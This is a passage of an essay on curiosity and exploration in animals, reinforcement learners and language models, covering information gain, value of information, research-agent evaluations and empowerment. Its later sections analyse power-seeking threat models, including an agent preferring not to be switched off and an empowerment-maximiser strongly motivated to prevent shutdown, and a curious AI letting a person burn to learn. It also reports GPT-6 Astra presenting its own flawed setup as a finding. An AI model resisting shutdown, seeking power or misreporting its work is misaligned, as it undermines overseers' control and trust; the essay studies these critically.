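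### A learner content with a false answer

Suppose somebody wonders which planet is the hottest, believes a friend who says it is Mercury, and stops wondering. The hottest planet is actually Venus, so their curiosity has ended in a false belief. That counts as success if curiosity aims at belief, but not if it aims at knowledge.

Carruthers's theory is unclear on this point. Nagel points out that Carruthers sometimes says curiosity is satisfied only when the agent comes to know a fact, and sometimes says its function is to acquire a belief that answers the question. "Mercury" answers the question in the second sense. She objects that a drive to acquire any belief at all would be of doubtful use, since it would make animals decisive without making them right. Carruthers could reply that evolution has shaped investigation so that it usually produces true beliefs.

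People's reactions to discovering the mistake support Nagel's view. Someone who learns that the friend was wrong will usually want the right answer, and will say that they never found out. They may react the same way if they learn that the friend said "Venus" but was only guessing, which suggests that a true belief isn't quite enough to satisfy curiosity either. But this evidence comes from creatures that can think about their own knowledge. A cat that mistakes a toy for a mouse and loses interest shows only that belief can end curiosity, which Nagel does not deny.

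A standard reward such as information gain can be as large for a false answer as for a true one. In the earlier example of a coin from a bag, suppose the coin has two heads, but a false report makes the agent 99% sure that it is fair. The agent receives an information gain of 0.92 bits for this change in its beliefs, exactly what it would have received for a true report of the same strength. It now expects only 0.01 bits from a toss, down from 0.31, so it has little reason to check the report. People high in deprivation curiosity similarly seem to be slightly too ready to accept a false answer.

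If the agent tosses the coin anyway, seven heads in a row are enough to make the two-headed coin the more likely one again. Nagel's claim that learners tend towards the truth therefore holds for agents that keep testing their beliefs, but a reward for information gain doesn't ensure that they keep doing so. A reward for compression progress gives some protection. If the agent had already stored a long run of heads, the false theory would not shorten the record, so the agent would get no reward for it.

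### Payment and curiosity

Machine-learning researchers usually add a curiosity reward to the task reward. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes this as a common way to formalise human curiosity too, and cites evidence that the brain processes extrinsic and intrinsic rewards similarly, or at least in highly overlapping circuits.

If intrinsic and external rewards add together, paying someone to do a puzzle should not make them less likely to do it later than if they had never been paid. Suppose the puzzle is worth 2 to them for its own sake and the best alternative is worth 1. A payment worth 3 raises the puzzle's value to 5. When the payment stops, its value should return to 2, still more than the alternative. An agent that had learned the higher value might take a while to unlearn it, and would do the puzzle too much in the meantime.

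Psychologists have found the opposite in people. In what they call the undermining effect, people rewarded for an activity they enjoy may do it less once the reward stops than if they had never been rewarded. Ady and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Matthias Gruber and Charan Ranganath, which concluded that "the effects of reward and curiosity are not additive" and that reward can undermine both curiosity and its benefit to memory. The review cites a 2010 brain-imaging study of the undermining effect by Kou Murayama and colleagues, and a 2011 experiment in which money improved people's memory only for boring material. If the effects of money and interest simply added up, money should also have improved memory for the interesting material, unless people already remembered that about as well as they could.

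A fading novelty bonus could look like the undermining effect. People who are paid may do more puzzles and lose interest because they have got used to them. An experimenter can rule this out by comparing them with unpaid people who have done as many puzzles.

One could repair the formula by letting payment shrink the intrinsic part:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + k\,r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

where $k$ is 1 for someone who has never received payment and falls when payment begins. If $k$ is still 0.4 after the payment stops, the puzzle is worth only 0.8, and the person turns to the alternative. This reproduces the effect without explaining it. Deci and Ryan's theory suggests an explanation, that payment makes people feel they are no longer acting by choice. To represent that, an agent would need some estimate of why it is doing the puzzle, as well as of how much reward the puzzle brings.

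## Whether an agent must want knowledge or control for its own sake

An agent can have good reason to pay for information without being curious. Suppose it can open one of two boxes and keep what is inside. The first box holds 5, and the second holds either 0 or 10 with equal probability. For a fee of 1, the agent can look inside the second box before it chooses.

An agent that doesn't look in the second box gets 5 on average, whichever box it picks. If it looks, half the time it finds 10 and takes it, and half the time it finds 0 and takes the 5 from the first box. That averages 7.5, or 6.5 after the fee of 1. Looking is worthwhile at any fee below 2.5, even though the agent gets no reward for information.

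Decision theorists call this 2.5 the value of information. It depends on whether the answer could change the agent's choice, which information gain ignores:

| Second box holds | Information from looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 1 bit | 2.5 |
| 4 or 6 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | 1 bit | 0 |

In the last row, the agent will take the first box whatever it sees, so an agent that wants information only as a means won't pay to look. An agent with an extra reward of 2 per bit would pay the fee of 1 to look into a box it will never choose. The first agent's curiosity, if it counts as curiosity, is instrumental, while the second agent's is intrinsic.

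### The argument that a capable mind needs no curiosity drive

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a capable mind could get the benefits of curiosity without wanting knowledge for its own sake. He compares curiosity with the instinct to survive. A robot that fetches coffee has to avoid trucks, but it doesn't have to fear death. It only has to work out that it can't fetch coffee if it is wrecked, and reject any plan that involves walking into traffic.

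A machine with difficult goals probably has to notice when something surprises or confuses it, and keep investigating until it has an explanation. People do this partly because they are curious, but a machine could do it because explanations are useful for achieving its goals.

Soares separates three claims that people often confuse: that such a machine will do what curious people do, that it will have a drive like theirs, and that it will value satisfying its curiosity for its own sake. Only the first follows from the machine's need to learn. He leaves open whether the machine might develop something vaguely like a human drive, but suspects it won't value curiosity for its own sake.

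"Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, takes a related view of trained agents. It proposes that maximising reward could be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. On this view, exploration is one of those abilities, and training will produce it wherever it increases reward. That requires an environment with something the agent can learn and use, and an agent that operates long enough and remembers enough to benefit.

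A fleet of robots that share their experience might not need individual curiosity. Each robot could act on one hypothesis until it succeeded or wrecked itself, and the shared model would learn from the result. The fleet would explore well even though no single robot would look curious.

### Sparse rewards and short lives

The agent with the boxes knew what each might contain and how likely that was, but learners often don't know this. An agent that has never found anything in a box has no reason to look in one.

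This is roughly Nagel's reply. She grants that an incurious program such as AlphaZero can gain knowledge, but argues that chess suits such a learner because it sees the whole board and a game averages only 40 moves per side. An animal sees only a small part of its surroundings, and food is rare among its many other sensations. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, Nagel cites an estimate that random actions reach the first key about once in 500,000 attempts. An animal would starve before making that many attempts, though a computer can make them.

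Nagel also draws on two earlier arguments. Gianluca Baldassarre, who studies motivation in animals and robots, argued in 2011 that external rewards alone would never teach animals complex behaviour, because animals learn badly when a reward comes long after the behaviour that earned it and would rarely find a long useful sequence of actions by chance. Singh and colleagues argued in 2010 that intrinsic motivation leads an agent to pick up "readily available building blocks" that it can combine later.

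Building blocks could greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, with four possible actions at each step, random attempts succeed about once in a million. But if each half of the sequence produces something interesting by itself, such as a noise or a moving part, an agent rewarded for novelty can find each half in about a thousand attempts, and then only has to put the two together.

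Singh is an author of both the 2010 and 2021 papers, and the two positions are less opposed than they look. The replies show that a built-in drive can make learning much faster, but not that a mind needs the drive once it has learned.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes a position in between. He expects designers of advanced reinforcement-learning agents to include a curiosity reward, because training in a complex world would probably fail without one. They could perhaps switch it off once the agent is intelligent enough to see for itself when investigating would help. The agent would then seek knowledge as a means to its other goals, just as AlphaZero protects its queen without a special reward for keeping it, or a person may read a very boring book because it will be useful.

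Language models complicate the argument about sparse rewards. They have already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including what curious people found out, so a model facing a locked door can look for a key without being curious itself.

### Exploration in agents whose training is public

If reward alone can teach exploration, how far ahead the training counts reward should matter. Suppose the first box now holds 6, the agent can't look before choosing, and it plays two rounds with the same contents each time. The first box is the best choice for a single round, and choosing it twice earns 12. Starting with the second box earns only 5 on average, but the agent learns what that box holds. In the second round it can take the 10 if it found it, or the 6 from the first box if it didn't. That round earns 8 on average, which brings the average total to 13. The agent therefore has a reason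 to try the second box only if it is trained on the total reward from both rounds.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies this idea to language models. Its method maximises reward over a series of attempts, so what the model learns in one attempt can increase its reward in the next. In Minesweeper, models trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and kept more of the original model's variety.

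Training on individual tasks can instead make agents worse at exploring. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), language-model agents explored text-based worlds with no task except to gather as much useful information as they could. The study measured how many important objects, places and situations they discovered. The models explored poorly, and reinforcement learning on tasks could make them worse. A second agent then used the first agent's findings to attempt tasks, and shallow exploration could hurt its performance.

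These results support "reward is enough", provided the benefits of exploring arrive within the period over which training counts reward. This condition is hard to meet, because much of what a curious person learns becomes useful years later or never.

### Language models as researchers

Scientific research is a harder test of whether a model can seek information well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second model wrote the code in every run. Each run had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt at each task set the standard.

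Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score with half the computing time. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Choosing experiments efficiently means weighing the value of information, since an experiment uses computing time and is worth running only if its result could change what the researcher does next. A model that can predict the result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs. The models have closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the score will stay the same and predicting as well as random variation allows.

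In another test, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking, instead of waiting, while its experiments ran. It began writing down predictions in advance, setting conditions for abandoning an experiment, and searching the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18 times) includes no change. One might expect these habits of a curious researcher, but they appeared without further training, so they did not need a new reward.

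The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied from run to run and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented component in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, but the experts' submissions contained none either.

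Other tests give less favorable results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, and on research tasks the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a curious researcher would have wondered why so many answers were blank.

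The kind of task probably explains part of the difference. In TasteVal, every experiment gets a clear score, so a model can see that it could beat its first attempt. In Epoch's tasks, the model often has to judge this for itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by half or slightly more, though with so few tasks this could be chance. The models responded sensibly, building their own tests in almost every run.

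Models also seem better at answering questions than at choosing them. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) reports a blind comparison of models' work with the published work of the political economist Jim Snyder. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of the time on study design, but every OpenAI model won less than half the time on choice of research question, where only Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that when agents had to discover a new training technique, the best achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human invention.

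The behaviour of these models doesn't show whether they have a drive to find things out, because several causes could produce the same behaviour and AI companies don't publish all the rewards they use in training. A model may experiment well because its training rewarded good results, because it imitates what researchers have written, or because its developers added an exploration bonus. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that skill at experimenting may be a by-product of general improvement. A model that settles for its first attempt may lack curiosity, or its training may have rewarded finishing quickly. It may also judge quality poorly, which would fit another of Hong's findings, that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

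These tests show that a model can seek information well when it helps with an assigned goal. They don't show whether a curiosity reward helped to produce this skill, or whether the model would want the information if it didn't help with the goal. A test of the second point would resemble the box that holds 0 or 4: the model would have to give something up to learn an answer that can't affect the task.

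Even that test could mislead. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. The models explored much more when the payoffs were negative than when they were equivalent but positive. Options worth −3 and −1, for instance, pose the same problem as options worth 1 and 3, and trying them is equally informative. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models have learned from their training text to expect rewards on a certain scale. A model that expects positive numbers may keep searching after a −1 because it treats −1 as a bad result, whether or not it wants to know more.

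### Whether a curious AI would preserve people

Some people think it would protect humanity if an advanced AI valued knowledge as an end. When Elon Musk launched the company xAI in 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI, one that tried to understand the universe, would be on humanity's side because people make the universe more interesting. Schmidhuber has predicted that curious AIs will be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that made them, at least until they fully understand it.

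That last qualification matters because a reward for learning fades as the agent learns. But people are much harder to predict than the box in the lamp room, and they keep doing new things, so they might stay interesting to the agent for a very long time.

For the argument to work, the AI would also have to learn more from people than from anything else it could do with the same land, energy and computers. Soares doubts this, since keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. The AI would also have to learn most from people who are alive, free and well, but it might learn nearly as much from a few people in captivity or from a disaster.

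Byrnes objects that curiosity can conflict directly with human welfare. He imagines an AI that could save him from a burning house but is also very curious about how people behave when they are on fire. Suppose its reward is

$$r = \text{welfare} + k \times \text{information}$$

and rescuing him at once is worth 10 in welfare and teaches it nothing, while watching first is worth 0 in welfare and yields 3 bits. The AI will watch if $k$ is above 3.3. A smaller $k$ would save Byrnes, but as long as $k$ is positive, a large enough discovery could outweigh the harm.

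Curiosity might help the AI notice more ways to rescue him, but Byrnes replies that this concerns the AI's abilities rather than its goals. An AI that only wants to save him also has a reason to look for a fire hose, and it will stop looking when the search takes more time than it is likely to save. In Byrnes's view, an AI that was as useful to people as possible would explore and ask questions only for that kind of reason.

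A curious AI might still be safe if it cared enough about people, but its safety would come from that concern, and curiosity would be at best a weak substitute for it.

### Empowerment and power-seeking

An agent can also want control as a means to something else. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives the best-known argument for this. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of three, and a designer assigns rewards to the four outcomes at random. The best outcome is behind the second door three times out of four. Under most goals, the agent therefore does better by choosing the door with more options, and for the same reason it does better by not being switched off. Because control is only a means here, the agent can give it up once it reaches the outcome it wants.

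Hayashi and Takahashi argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) that power-seeking can also follow directly from maximising empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where both give the same short-term reward. An agent that cares only about that reward may be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions.

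This much is nearly true by definition. Their more ambitious claim is that an ideal reward maximiser also maximises empowerment, even if nobody designed it to. The ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and plans for the most reward. It would need unlimited computation. A variant called Self-AIXI avoids some of the planning by learning to predict its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi derive an equation that, in simplified form, is

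$$\mathcal{E} = I - \sum_i D(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)$$

where $I$ is the agent's empowerment, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\zeta$ is the agent's prediction of its own actions, and $D$ is the divergence between the two at each step. They call $\mathcal{E}$ variational empowerment. As the agent learns, the divergence falls to zero and $\mathcal{E}$ rises, and they conclude that it is maximising its empowerment.

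The equation doesn't support that conclusion. Learning can raise $\mathcal{E}$ only as far as $I$, and it can do so without changing $I$. In the earlier lamp room example, a decoder that gave the correct button 90% probability yielded an empowerment estimate of 0.85 bits. A perfect decoder would raise the estimate to 1 bit, but the agent would have no more control than before and no new reason to go to the hub. Hayashi and Takahashi present no experiments, so their only support for the claim is this derivation and the example of the two regions.

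If a designer does make empowerment the reward, concluding that the agent will seek power over people still requires further premises. The outcomes counted in the reward must include things that people also want to control. The simulated robot whose reward counted its own position and joints merely went to the middle of its arena. The agent must also look far enough ahead for money or computers to increase its options, and people must be able to reduce those options.

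Where these premises hold, the logarithm in the formula makes some incentives much stronger than others. An agent that can reliably bring about 1,024 different outcomes has 10 bits of empowerment. It would gain 1 bit by doubling the number of outcomes, but lose all 10 by being switched off. It would therefore have a much stronger reason to prevent a shutdown than to expand its options, although its reason to expand them would never quite disappear.

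### Rewarding an AI for people's empowerment

Some researchers have proposed giving an AI the goal of increasing people's control. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested replacing Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics with empowerment. A robot would look after the empowerment of the people around it as well as its own. The idea is attractive because the robot wouldn't need to know what anyone wants, because actions like unlocking a door or fetching a tool help with many different goals.

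However, people usually want options in order to use them. Someone with savings can buy many things, but after buying a house they can no longer afford most of them. A robot rewarded only for that person's empowerment would have a reason to prevent the purchase. In the four-room world, it would keep bringing people back to the hub, where they have 2 bits of empowerment, even if they wanted to stay in the lamp room, where they have 1.

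A second person makes the goal harder to define. Suppose Ann can bring about eight outcomes and Ben two, which gives them 3 bits and 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot rearranges things so that Ann has 16 outcomes and Ben has one, they have 4 bits and 0. The total is still 4 bits, so a robot rewarded for the total would have no reason to avoid taking away Ben's only choice, and a robot rewarded for Ann's empowerment alone would have a reason to take it away. Rewarding the robot for the empowerment of whoever has least would protect Ben but give it no reason to help Ann.

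The measure also ignores how much each outcome matters to the person. A wheelchair that can take someone to any of 1,000 places provides about 10 bits. A panel of 100 lights, each with its own switch, provides 100 bits, so the robot would score higher by installing the panel. A designer could tell the robot not to count lights, but would then have to decide which outcomes people care about, which the proposal was meant to avoid.
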